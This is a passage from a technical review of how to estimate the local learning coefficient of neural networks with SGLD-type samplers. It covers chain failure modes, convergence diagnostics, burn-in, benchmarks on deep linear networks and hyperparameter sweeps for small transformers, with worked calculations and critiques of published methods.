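λ̂_t = [ (t − 1) λ̂_(t−1) + nβ( L(w_t) − L(w*) ) ] / t

Starting from λ̂_0 = 0, the program can update the estimate at every step without storing earlier losses. Hoogland and colleagues average the updates over all chains and plot the result over the individual chains' curves, so a single abnormal chain is easy to see.

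The running estimate lags behind the loss because it averages over every step since the start. If the loss approaches its plateau exponentially with a time constant of 100 steps, then after 1,000 steps it has completed all but 0.005% of its rise, but the running estimate is still 10% low. After 10,000 steps the estimate is 1% low. Restarting the average after the burn-in removes most of this lag. Averaging can also obscure a chain that escapes near the end, because the running estimate may bend only gently even when the raw loss trace drops clearly.

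### Four ways a chain fails

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence: the loss explodes or becomes "not a number" | The step is too large for the sharpest direction | Lower ε | More steps to explore equally far |
| Slow upward drift | Weakly curved directions have not settled | Lengthen the chain and burn-in, or raise ε | Computing time, or a risk of divergence |
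| Frozen chain: flat near L(w*) from the start | ε is tiny, or γ is very large | Raise ε or lengthen the chain, or lower γ | Divergence or computing time, or easier escape |
| Escape: the loss falls to a new, lower level | The pull is too weak to hold the chain, or the steps are too large | Raise γ, lower ε or shorten the chain | Weak directions count for less |

A diverging chain is easy to recognise, but a nearly unstable direction can inflate the estimate while the loss trace still looks flat. Lau and colleagues found that larger models tend to need smaller steps, and therefore longer chains.

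Frozen chains are harder to distinguish from good ones because their traces are flat, they agree with each other, and their low estimates may be correct. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) describes a critical point whose LLC is exactly 0 because the loss is constant around it. Two extra runs can separate the cases. If the step is too small, the weights are still spreading freely, and doubling the chain length roughly doubles the estimate. If γ is too large, a longer chain doesn't change the estimate, but halving γ roughly doubles it. If the region really is degenerate, neither change should affect the estimate much.

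A chain can escape for two reasons, which need different remedies. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and gradually lowering ε, while lengthening the chain so that the trace still levels off. This works if the chain escaped because its steps were too large. But the localized posterior may also extend into the region of lower loss. In that case, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the total running time (their product) unchanged, and the chain is about as likely to get there. Only a larger γ or a shorter running time will keep it near w*, and either one tightens the localization. Lau and colleagues also warn that too large a γ overwhelms the gradient and makes the sampler insensitive to the local geometry.

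### The acceptance-probability check

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting, and they strongly recommend a check borrowed from an older sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes a Langevin step from x to y and then decides at random whether to take it. It accepts with probability:

min( 1, π(y) q(x|y) / [ π(x) q(y|x) ] )

Here π is the target density and q(y|x) is the density of proposing y from x. If MALA rejects the proposal, the chain stays at x for another step. Under this rule, when the chain is distributed as π, it moves between any two points equally often in each direction, so it keeps the exact target distribution. Vollmer and colleagues explain that this accept–reject step corrects the error from cutting continuous time into steps. The smaller that error, the closer the acceptance probability is to 1.

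For the localized posterior and the SGLD update used here, the two ingredients are:

log π(w) = −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² + constant

log q(y|x) = −‖y − x − (ε/2)∇log π(x)‖² / (2ε) + constant

Code should use these formulas, not the ones in Lau and colleagues' appendix, which swap π(x) with π(y), give log π the wrong sign and omit the γ term. The swap and the wrong sign cancel in the ratio of densities, but the wrong sign also reverses the gradient inside q.

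SGLD never rejects a step. Lau and colleagues write that a real acceptance step for stochastic-gradient samplers is usually ineffective or inefficient, so they compute the probability only as a warning, for perhaps one step in twenty. They recommend an average between 0.90 and 0.95. Their preprint then gives the adjustment backwards, advising a larger step when acceptance is below this range and a smaller one when it is above. This contradicts their own explanation that large steps cause the numerical error. **If acceptance is below 0.90, decrease ε. If it is above 0.95, a larger ε will save computing time.**

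In the quadratic case, the logarithm of the ratio for one direction with total stiffness a = nβh + γ simplifies to (εa²/8)(x² − y²). Averaging over a settled chain gives the values below, which help interpret the target range. They assume exact gradients and a negligible step-size error in every other direction.

| Number of directions with this εa | εa | Average acceptance | Overestimate of their contribution |
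|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 33% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.64 | Tenfold |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.90 | 0.3% |

The second row is the nearly unstable direction from the earlier calculation. It barely affects the estimate for a large network but pulls the acceptance probability far below the target. In the last row, a million equally stiff directions each contribute a tiny error, and acceptance falls to 0.90 even though the estimate is off by only 0.3%. For large networks, staying within the target range can therefore require a much smaller step than estimating the LLC accurately does, and a user who misses the range may still have an accurate estimate. Rerunning with half the step size and twice as many steps would show whether the estimate is accurate.

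The check can also miss the bias from minibatch noise. If a program uses the same minibatch to compute π and the gradients at both x and y, it tests the step only on that batch's loss and doesn't measure the noise between batches. Acceptance can then look excellent while minibatch noise inflates the estimate.

Coullon, South and Nemeth (2023), in *Efficient and generalizable tuning strategies for stochastic gradient MCMC*, go further and say that the standard methods of tuning by acceptance rate cannot be used for these samplers. They instead choose the settings by minimizing a Stein discrepancy, which measures the mismatch between the draws and the target. An acceptance rate of 0.90 therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, but a low rate still suggests that the steps are too large. For their deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues tuned the settings once per model size. Average acceptance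 varied between networks, with a tail of low values, and they treat those low-acceptance runs as possibly poor estimates.

### Convergence statistics

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used some of the standard statistical tests of whether a chain has settled. They applied them to SGLD chains for transformers with 2.65 million parameters, running eight chains of 4,000 steps at each checkpoint and discarding the first 2,500 steps of each. They set nβ = 30, ε = 0.00005 and γ = 0.01.

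The Geweke diagnostic compares the mean of the first 10% of the remaining draws with the mean of the last 50%. It divides the difference by its standard error, and values between −2 and 2 count as a pass. Most of Carroll and colleagues' chains failed badly. They attributed this to tiny trends in tightly clustered draws, and substituted the relative percentage difference (RPD):

RPD = 100% × (mean of last 50% − mean of first 10%) / overall mean

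Carroll and colleagues found an RPD below 1% at 16 of the 25 checkpoints they examined and below 2% at 22. The exceptions, mainly the final checkpoints of models trained on few distinct tasks, also had the traces that looked least settled. Carroll and colleagues accepted the settings as a compromise that let them use the same values everywhere.

They had good reason to distrust the Geweke diagnostic. A constant small trend becomes more statistically significant as the number of draws grows, so the diagnostic can reject a chain over a difference too small to matter. Suppose the LLC draws are independent, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two windows hold 150 and 750 draws. An RPD of 0.9% then gives a Geweke value of 5.

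But SGLD draws are not independent. If only one draw in ten is effectively independent, the correct value in this example is 1.6, which passes. Slow correlations are hard to detect in a short window, so the program may underestimate the standard error and report a value that is too large. In that case the chain has too few independent draws to show whether a trend exists, so a pass would not show that it has settled.

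A small RPD is also weak evidence for a plateau. In the quadratic calculation, Carroll and colleagues' settings give a settling time of about 670 steps for a direction with curvature 1 and about 64,500 steps for one with curvature 0.01. The contribution from directions with curvature 0.01 would still be rising almost in proportion to the step count, and a chain made up entirely of such directions would have an RPD of about 32%. An RPD of 1% could therefore mean that these directions supply 3% of the estimate so far. Since they would have reached only 5% of their final contribution, the settled estimate could be about 60% higher.

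Nobody knows whether those transformers have enough weak directions for this to happen. But the example shows that the RPD measures how fast the estimate is changing, not how far it still has to move. The RPD is an even weaker check if the means are of the raw loss, because the starting loss then increases the denominator but not the drift. Ignoring Geweke was reasonable if the goal was a repeatable number from a fixed, short chain. But the RPD isn't enough to show that the chains had reached the localized posterior, and running a few of them ten times longer would be a more direct test. The underconverged checkpoints matter most for comparisons, because they cluster in one group of models and their errors won't cancel.

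The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares chains with one another. If W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chain means, then for long chains it is approximately:

R̂ = √(1 + B/W)

Carroll and colleagues cite the usual R̂ thresholds of 1.1 and 1.2. At 1.1, the standard deviation of the chain means can still be 0.46 times the standard deviation within a chain. Minibatch noise makes the test easier to pass because it increases the within-chain variance, W. A bigger problem is that LLC chains all start at w*, while the statistic works best when chains start far apart and then converge. Frozen chains agree almost perfectly, and so do chains that drift upwards at the same rate. A high R̂ is therefore useful evidence that at least one chain has behaved differently, but a low R̂ is only weak evidence that the chains have settled.

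The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would give the same random error as the correlated ones. For N draws with correlation ρ_k between draws k steps apart, it is:

ESS = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_k)

For a quadratic direction of curvature a, N draws at step size ε are equivalent to about Nεa/2 independent draws. At curvature 1, the 1,500 draws that Carroll and colleagues retained per chain are equivalent to only 1.1 independent draws, or about 9 over eight chains. The estimate can still be fairly precise because it sums over many directions whose fluctuations partly cancel. If 200 such directions give λ = 100, the standard error is about √(100/9), or 3.3.

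An effective sample size (ESS) computed from minibatch losses can exaggerate how much of the neighbourhood the chain has explored. Most of the variation in these losses may come from the batches, which change at every step, so the draws look nearly independent even when the weights have hardly moved. In that case, the ESS is still suitable for computing an error bar on the mean loss.

All these statistics are used to check whether a chain has settled, but Hitchcock and Hoogland point to negative results suggesting that global convergence may not occur at all. They say current theory doesn't explain why stochastic-gradient samplers still recover useful local information.

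### Burn-in and the number of chains

Comparing the chain length with 1/(εγ), the settling time of a flat direction, shows what the burn-in can achieve.

| Model | Chains | Steps per chain | Steps discarded | 1/(εγ), in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 20 | 200 | None listed | 10 |
| Regression transformer (Hoogland and colleagues) | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
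| Regression transformers (Carroll and colleagues) | 8 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2 million |
| Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters (Lau and colleagues) | 1 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 50 million |

In the first two rows, the pull is strong enough for every direction to settle. Averaging over the language model's whole chain lowers the estimate by at most about 5%, and 1,000 burn-in steps are plenty for the first regression transformer.

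In the last two rows, a weakly curved direction cannot settle during the run, however the user splits the steps between burn-in and sampling. If the landscape has many such directions, the loss keeps rising throughout the run, so a longer burn-in gives a higher estimate. Two runs are then comparable only if they share the same burn-in, chain length and step size. Lau and colleagues discard 90% of each chain, both here and for their ResNet18 image classifiers. This wastes draws, but it averages the loss over the most settled part of the trace.

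More chains reduce the random error, which is roughly the standard deviation of the chain estimates divided by the square root of their number. That standard deviation is itself uncertain by about 40% with four chains, 24% with ten and 16% with twenty. Extra chains cannot correct an error they all share, such as stopping too early. If the traces still slope upwards, longer chains are a better use of computing time. A single chain is risky even when it is long, because the user has nothing to compare it with.

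### Negative estimates

The true LLC cannot be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is wrong. Either the average loss along the chain really was below L(w*), or the program measured one of these two losses inaccurately. It is often possible to tell which from the shape of the loss trace.

If the centre is not a minimum, the loss usually falls from the first steps in every chain. As calculated earlier, the effect is worst at large nβ. A good test is to run the sampler without the injected noise and with full-dataset gradients. The weights will stay where they are if the centre is a minimum, but the loss will fall if the centre is on a slope. The test can miss an exact saddle point, where the gradient is zero, unless the user first nudges the weights slightly.

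A fully trained network can fail this test. Lau and colleagues trained some of their ResNet18 models with an added penalty α‖w‖², but ran SGLD on the loss without it. If such a model has fully converged, the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, so the gradient of the unpenalized loss is −2αw*, and increasing the size of the weights lowers the loss that SGLD uses. Weights trained on one dataset and sampled on another can also have a nonzero gradient.

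More training may remove the slope. Including the penalty in the sampled loss removes the mismatch but changes which landscape the LLC describes. At an intermediate checkpoint, the slope is part of what the user wants to study. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when γ is large enough. The estimates can then be plotted over training, but a large γ also brings the estimator closer to measuring ordinary curvature.

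When chains escape, by contrast, the loss typically rises and levels off, then drops below the starting loss. The drop usually comes at a different step in each chain, and some chains may never drop. Escape doesn't always make the estimate negative, so a positive estimate can also be wrong because of it.

An error in the reference loss L(w*) shifts the whole trace relative to the zero line without changing its shape. Suppose the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1 and the program measures L(w*) on a single batch of 1,024. The typical error is about 0.03, and the estimate multiplies it by nβ, which gives an error of 4.6 at nβ = 148 and 2,250 at nβ = 72,000. Every draw and every chain shares this error if they use the same reference, so averaging more of them doesn't reduce it.

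One remedy is to compute L(w*) over the full dataset that the batches come from, as Lau and colleagues' algorithm does, which takes one pass through the data. Alternatively, the program can compute the loss at w* on the same batch as each draw and average the differences. The noise largely cancels because both losses use the same examples, but every draw then needs an extra forward pass.

### Discarding chains that escape

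Chen and colleagues studied escape in a toy model of superposition, a small autoencoder that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. Its loss has critical points where the weight vectors form regular polygons, and the exact LLC is known for some of these points. When they used the same SGLD settings across whole training runs, some estimates were negative because chains moved from high-loss polygons to lower-loss ones.

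Their figures are λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874 for the pentagon, and λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819 for the hexagon. Their dataset has 5,000 examples, so nβ = 587 if the sampler used the usual β = 1/log n. If it also used these losses, a chain that started at the pentagon but spent all its time around the hexagon would return about 8.5 − 12.1 = −3.6, where 12.1 is nβ times the difference in loss.

For their table of known critical points, Chen and colleagues ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from each point with γ = 0.1. They discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the draws had a lower loss than the critical point. They put points with similar losses into groups of three, and for each group they chose a step size by hand so that most chains passed this test. The chosen values ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

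| Critical point | Exact LLC | Estimate from retained chains | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| Pentagon with one positive extra bias | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

Discarding escaped chains is reasonable because the LLC concerns a neighbourhood of w*, and a chain in another valley no longer samples that neighbourhood. Keeping only the chains that stay approximates restricting sampling to the bounded neighbourhood in the definition.

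But the rule selects chains by their loss, the quantity being averaged, which tends to push the estimate upwards. Minibatch noise makes this worse. If a healthy chain's recorded losses have a standard deviation of σ, mostly because of the batches, more than 5% of them fall below the starting loss whenever λ is less than about 1.6nβσ. At nβ = 587 and σ = 0.01, that limit is 9.7, higher than any exact value in the table, so the rule would reject healthy chains and keep those with unusually high losses. Applying the rule to full-data losses avoids the minibatch noise and takes little compute in a model this small.

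The test can also accept a chain that gives a wrong estimate. A pentagon chain that spends exactly 5% of its steps around the hexagon passes, but it returns about 6.5 instead of 7. All three estimates in the table are too high. Selection for high losses would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

Choosing the step size by the pass rate can also affect the estimates in a way that isn't visible in the discarded chains. With the chain length fixed, the smallest step gives one-hundredth of the running time of the largest. Under the same assumption about β, and counting every step, a direction of curvature 0.1 would reach about 13% of its settled contribution at the smallest step and 97% at the largest. The points with the smallest steps also have the lowest estimates in the study, between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues report that the ordering of the estimates agrees with theory. Comparisons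 within a group support this more strongly than comparisons between groups, where the step size may have caused part of the difference.

Lau and colleagues removed divergent chains and negative estimates by hand from their ResNet18 experiments. They say these cases were too rare to change the curves and only widened the error bars. Removal distorts a curve more when failures are concentrated in one model or one stage of training, because it then affects some points more than others. Cutting each chain when it escapes keeps more data, but the shortened chains may not have settled. Whichever rule a study uses, readers need the number of chains removed at each point and the estimate with those chains included.

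## Tests on networks whose coefficient is known

A loss trace can reveal a bad run, but checking an estimate's accuracy requires a network whose coefficient is already known. Exact calculation is intractable for almost all networks, with deep linear networks the main exception. They multiply the input by a series of weight matrices, so the output is W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x. The product of these matrices is itself a single matrix, and many different sets of factors produce it, which makes the loss landscape degenerate.

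### The exact formula

The mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. It depends only on the layer widths and on r, the rank of the product matrix. If all N layers have width d, it simplifies to:

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N)

where a is the remainder when d − r is divided by N. With one layer this gives d²/2, half the number of weights, because a single matrix has no degeneracy. For width 1,000 and rank 500, the coefficient is 500,000 with one layer, 468,750 with two and 443,750 with ten, although the ten-layer network has ten million weights. Lau and colleagues evaluated the general formula for random architectures with up to 800 hidden layers and also found that the coefficient falls with depth.

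The smallest degenerate case is a network with two layers of width 1 whose target output is zero. Its loss is proportional to u²v², where u and v are the weights, and the formula gives the correct coefficient of 1/2.

### Random networks with up to 100 million parameters

Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes. For each network they drew the number of layers and the width of each layer, and filled the weight matrices with Gaussian random numbers. They then reduced the rank of each matrix to a random value with probability 50%. The inputs were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, and the targets were the network's own outputs without noise, so w* was an exact global minimum.

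Every run used γ = 1, a batch size of 500 and β = 1/log n, and discarded the first 90% of the chain. The other settings varied by size class:

| Parameters | Layers | Widths | ε | Steps | n | Running time (ε × steps) | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 0.005 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 0.005 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 0.005 | 100 |
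| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 0.0025 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 0.001 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 0.001 | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across all six classes. They remained accurate when Lau and colleagues replaced w* with weights found by 50,000 steps of ordinary training. The paper shows the errors in plots and gives no average error. Its main plot has logarithmic axes covering several orders of magnitude, so an error of 10% or 20% is hard to see.

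Chains this short can be accurate because flat directions contribute nothing to λ, so only the curved ones have to settle. With the settings for the largest class, a direction of curvature 0.05 completes 96% of its rise during the burn-in. Short chains therefore work if few directions have positive curvatures much below 0.05.

Lau and colleagues report 600 runs in total, including failures, but the table lists 545, and the reported accuracy applies only to those. If they planned 100 runs per class, 46 of the 55 missing runs are from the largest class. They mention both diverging chains and limited computing resources, but don't say how many runs were lost to each.

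A single step size also had to work for very different networks, since those in the largest class have anywhere from 2 to 40 layers. This accounts for the spread in acceptance probabilities mentioned earlier. Lau and colleagues explain that the right step size depends on more than network size, because the local geometry differs between networks and between regions of the same network.

The paper gives every matrix entry a variance of 1, but the code presumably scaled the weights down. Without scaling, forty such matrices about 1,750 wide would enlarge the input by a factor of roughly 10⁶⁵, far beyond the range of single-precision numbers. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the scale in the code, because it affects the curvature and therefore the largest stable ε.

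### A global formula for a local quantity

Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient at any global minimum, whereas the estimator measures the coefficient at one particular minimum. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe the same experiments and say they expect the two values to be close but aren't certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula gives only a lower bound for these random networks.

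The formula can give a value well below the local coefficient. Suppose all layers have width d and only one matrix has reduced rank. The others are invertible, so after any small change to them, exactly one choice of the remaining matrix restores the original product. The loss therefore rises quadratically in d² independent directions, and the local coefficient is d²/2 at any depth. With ten layers, width 1,000 and rank 500, this is 500,000, while the formula gives 443,750, so an estimate that matched the formula would be 11% too low. In a deep network whose rank is close to zero, the true value is almost twice the formula's.

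Lau and colleagues' procedure reduces the rank of exactly one matrix in half of all two-layer networks and in about one in six five-layer networks. The layers in these networks have unequal widths, so the gap will be a different size than in this example. But close agreement with the formula doesn't by itself show that an estimate is close to the local coefficient.

### SGLD against a full-gradient sampler

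Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with MALA, which they ran on full-dataset gradients. They used a ReLU network (one that replaces negative activations with zero) with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty neurons, and ten outputs. Its coefficient is unknown, so the experiment tests only whether the two samplers agree.

The datasets ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples. Both samplers used ε = 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n, and SGLD used γ = 1 and batches of 32. The two samplers' estimates agreed at every dataset size ("almost exactly", according to Furman and Lau), and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

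The samplers probably agreed because the targets were again noiseless, which keeps the gradient noise small near w*, so their agreement is not strong evidence that minibatch noise is harmless on ordinary noisy data. At the largest dataset size, nβ is about 8,700, or 271 times the batch size. For noisy data, the earlier formula predicts that minibatch noise would then raise the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 from 0.5 to about 3.5.

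We can roughly estimate how much this helps by assuming that the prediction errors are spread evenly over K outputs. The gradient for a single example then has variance of about 2λh/(K·nβ) in a direction of curvature h, which makes the minibatch error about 2λ/(Km) times the step-size error, instead of nβ/m times. This network has fewer than 900 parameters, so λ is below 450 and the ratio is below 3 instead of 271. The experiment therefore shows that small batches are safe when the network fits its data perfectly, but language models don't fit their data perfectly.

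Agreement also can't reveal errors that both samplers share. Both chains start at w*, so stopping too early would lower both estimates.

The comparison also tests minibatch gradients and minibatch losses together. Cai isolated the effect of noisy losses in toy models with a coefficient of 1/2 by updating the weights with exact gradients and adding noise only to the recorded losses. Cai's correction removes this measurement noise, but it cannot correct the error that arises when noisy gradients make the chain sample from the wrong distribution.

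### How the error changes with step size

Hitchcock and Hoogland designed a benchmark in which the local coefficient is known exactly. All layers in a network have the same width d, and there are two kinds of minima. "Special" minima are the most degenerate ones, where Aoyagi's formula gives the local value. To build one, they set every matrix to the same diagonal matrix with r ones, where r is at most d/2, then apply random changes of basis, which alter the weights but not the coefficient. "Generic" minima are usually less degenerate. Calculating their coefficients requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits these networks to about 10,000 parameters. The networks with special minima have from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

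Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one chain per network and compared five samplers over a range of step sizes: plain SGLD, two versions that adapt each weight's step size to its recent gradients (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two samplers that use momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT).

For networks with about 10 million parameters, every sampler had some step size at which the mean relative error was close to zero, but at those step sizes a significant fraction of plain SGLD's estimates were already "not a number". The average can also be near zero because underestimates from unsettled chains cancel overestimates from nearly unstable ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland found the same pattern in the other size classes.

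Adaptive steps help because a single ε must be small enough for the steepest direction, which can make it far too small for the others. Lau and colleagues met an extreme case when they rescaled adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The rescaling leaves the network's function and true LLC unchanged, but plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps. After they adjusted the step for each layer by hand, the estimate stayed constant across the rescalings.

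The samplers also fail differently. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD gives estimates that exceed the theoretical maximum, half the number of parameters, by orders of magnitude, and its loss traces show large spikes. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, without obvious signs in its traces. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the abrupt failure an advantage because users notice it. However, the theoretical maximum is a weak check on its own. In the ten-layer example above, it is 5 million, so an estimate could be eleven times too high without exceeding it.

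### Degenerate minima are harder

Plain SGLD was accurate at generic minima but consistently underestimated the coefficient at special ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated it at generic minima, though with less variance. This overestimation makes the case for adaptive samplers weaker than the step-size results alone suggest.

The formula suggests that special minima are difficult because a chain that settled only in the curved directions would miss part of the coefficient. At such a minimum, the loss has curvature in exactly r(2d − r) directions, which account for the first term, r(2d − r)/2. The rest of the coefficient comes from directions with no curvature at w*, where the loss rises only after the chain has moved some distance along several of them together. With ten layers of width 1,000, these directions account for 15% of the coefficient at rank 500 and 41% at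 rank 250.

Some of the underestimation may also come from the target distribution rather than from SGLD. For u²v² at nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, even an exact average over the localized posterior gives about 0.43 instead of 0.5. The benchmark scores each sampler by its distance from the true coefficient, so an exact sampler would score worse here than one whose upward bias cancelled the shortfall.

The benchmark's reference loss may add to the spread between networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland measure L(w*) on the first minibatch of the chain, and their targets contain noise. The estimator multiplies any error in that single measurement by nβ.

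### Preserving the order

Many studies use LLC estimates only to tell whether the LLC rose or fell, so only the order of the estimates has to be right. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often each sampler ordered a pair of networks correctly, and RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did better over a wider range of step sizes.

This test is easier than comparing checkpoints of one model, where the coefficients of neighbouring checkpoints may differ by only a few percent. In the 10-million-parameter class, widths range from 500 to 2,000, and the coefficient grows roughly with the square of the width. Many pairs of networks therefore have coefficients that differ severalfold, and even a crude estimate would rank them correctly.

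Furman and Lau came closer to that problem by following deep linear networks through training. The networks passed near a series of saddle points where they computed functions of increasing rank. The estimated LLC rose each time the training loss dropped, even though each chain ran for only 100 steps at ε = 10⁻⁶. But at every checkpoint Furman and Lau replaced the targets with the network's current outputs, which made the checkpoint an exact minimum, whereas an ordinary checkpoint can have a leftover gradient.

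### How far the results carry over to transformers

The numerical settings don't transfer from one model to another. Lau and colleagues stress that users must retune them for each model size, which complicates comparisons between models. Hitchcock and Hoogland tried step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³ on a transformer, which are thousands of times larger than those for the largest deep linear networks.

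The tuning rules have not been tested independently. Lau and colleagues say they based their recommendations largely on experience with deep linear networks, and they then used those recommendations to choose settings for the same kind of network. Furman and Lau say that knowing the true coefficients gave them strong feedback on their procedures. Their results show that some settings give accurate estimates for networks with 100 million parameters. The results are weaker evidence that someone who doesn't know the coefficient would find those settings, especially since plain SGLD in the later benchmark was accurate only where many chains diverged.

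Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, call them "mildly singular" because their learning coefficient is half the codimension of the set of minima (the number of independent directions that lead away from it). In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the coefficient. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, but its coefficient is 1/4 rather than 1/2. A method that only counted these directions would therefore give the right coefficient for every deep linear network, even though it would overestimate the coefficient for w⁴ by a factor of two.

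Other theoretical results could fill part of this gap. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) argues that ReLU networks have the same coefficients as linear ones, which could provide target values for some nonlinear networks, though not for attention layers. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds, which can reveal an overestimate but not an underestimate. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact local coefficient for any polynomial in two variables. A model with two weights is far simpler than a transformer, but some of these polynomials are strongly degenerate, and users could test their choice of nβ and γ on them.

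The most direct evidence about transformers concerns stability and comes from Hitchcock and Hoogland, who trained a four-layer transformer on text and estimated the LLC of individual attention heads over the course of training. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across the four step sizes than plain SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned "not a number", whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate. The finding that RMSPropSGLD is easier to tune therefore seems to carry over to transformers.

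There is much less reason to expect the accuracy to carry over to transformers. Transformers trained on text have noisy gradients even at a minimum. Published studies also usually sample them at nβ between about 20 and 150, while Lau and colleagues sampled their deep linear networks at 8,700 or 72,000. As calculated earlier, a lower nβ reduces both the minibatch error and the contribution of weakly curved directions. A closer test would use deep linear networks with noisy targets, sampled at nβ = 30 from special minima. Without such a test, an LLC estimate for a transformer is better treated as a relative measure under stated settings than as the true coefficient.

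## Hyperparameter sweeps on trained networks

The exact coefficient of an ordinary trained network is unknown, so users can't check an estimate against it. They run the estimator at many settings on a few checkpoints, rule out the settings whose chains fail, and use a rule to choose among the rest. Hoogland et al. and Carroll et al. both describe doing this for small transformers, and they chose very different values.

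### A grid over rescaled settings

Hoogland and colleagues ran their main sweep on the final checkpoint of a regression transformer, taken after 500,000 training steps. They used a grid over the noise variance ε, the gradient multiplier β̃ = εnβ/2 and the pull multiplier γ̃ = εγ/2.

Their rule of thumb is to first make ε large enough for the estimate to converge within the chain without making chains diverge. Subject to that, γ should be as small as possible without letting chains escape to better optima, and β should be as large as possible, up to 1/log n. They then tried the chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints, because chains can diverge there even with settings that work well at the end of training. They settled on ε = 0.0003 and 0.01 for both multipliers, which makes nβ and γ both about 67.

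The rule for γ depends on chain length, since a chain that stays near w* for 1,000 steps may escape after 10,000. If every chain is short, the rule puts no lower limit on γ.

The rescaled grid also has a trap. On a quadratic loss with curvature h and exact gradients, a settled chain returns:

λ̂ = β̃h / ( k(2 − k) ), where k = β̃h + γ̃

This formula doesn't contain ε because, with the multipliers fixed, changing ε rescales the whole random walk, and the factor nβ = 2β̃/ε cancels the change exactly. The estimate can therefore be constant across ε and still be wrong. With β̃h = 1.5 and no localization pull, it is 2 at every ε, four times the true value of 1/2.

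Varying ε alone in this grid is a temperature sweep. If the estimate changes, the cause must be something the quadratic calculation leaves out, such as minibatch noise, a leftover gradient or a loss that isn't quadratic at the distance the chain reaches. To test the step size alone, a user has to halve ε and both multipliers together.

### A search for a step-size plateau

Carroll and colleagues swept ε and nβ directly, which avoids this problem. Their transformers learned linear regression from examples in the prompt, and the models differed in how many distinct regression tasks their training data contained. The procedure went as follows:

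1. Pick a small subset of training runs and checkpoints.
2. At each one, run chains over a grid of ε and nβ, with 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws, and plot the estimate against ε.
3. Look for a step-size plateau, a range of ε over which the estimate hardly changes. In the plots it shows up as an "elbow".
4. Among the values of nβ that have a plateau, take the largest, to get as close as possible to n/log n.
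5. Take the largest ε that is still on the plateau, so that the chain can be shorter.
6. Plot loss traces at the chosen values, and use them to set the burn-in and the chain length.

They credit the elbow to A. K. Xu's 2024 master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, *Hyperparameter tuning for local learning coefficient estimation*. Using the procedure, they chose the settings given earlier (nβ = 30, ε = 0.00005 and γ = 0.01, with 2,500 of each chain's 4,000 steps discarded).

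An nβ of 30 is far below n/log n, which is about 8 million for their 153.6 million training samples. It is also a fifth of the 148 that the rule nβ = m/log m gives for their batch size. They don't say why they didn't go higher. The quadratic calculation sets no upper limit, because its curved directions respond to the product εnβ, so a tenfold increase in nβ just moves the plateau to a tenfold smaller ε. In practice, minibatch noise, leftover gradients or the smallest ε in the grid could have limited nβ.

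The sweep did not vary γ, which was fixed at 0.01, a hundred times smaller than the lowest value Lau and colleagues recommend. The final chains had a total running time of 0.2, which localizes them about as strongly as γ = 5 would, so any γ well below 5 would have given nearly the same estimate.

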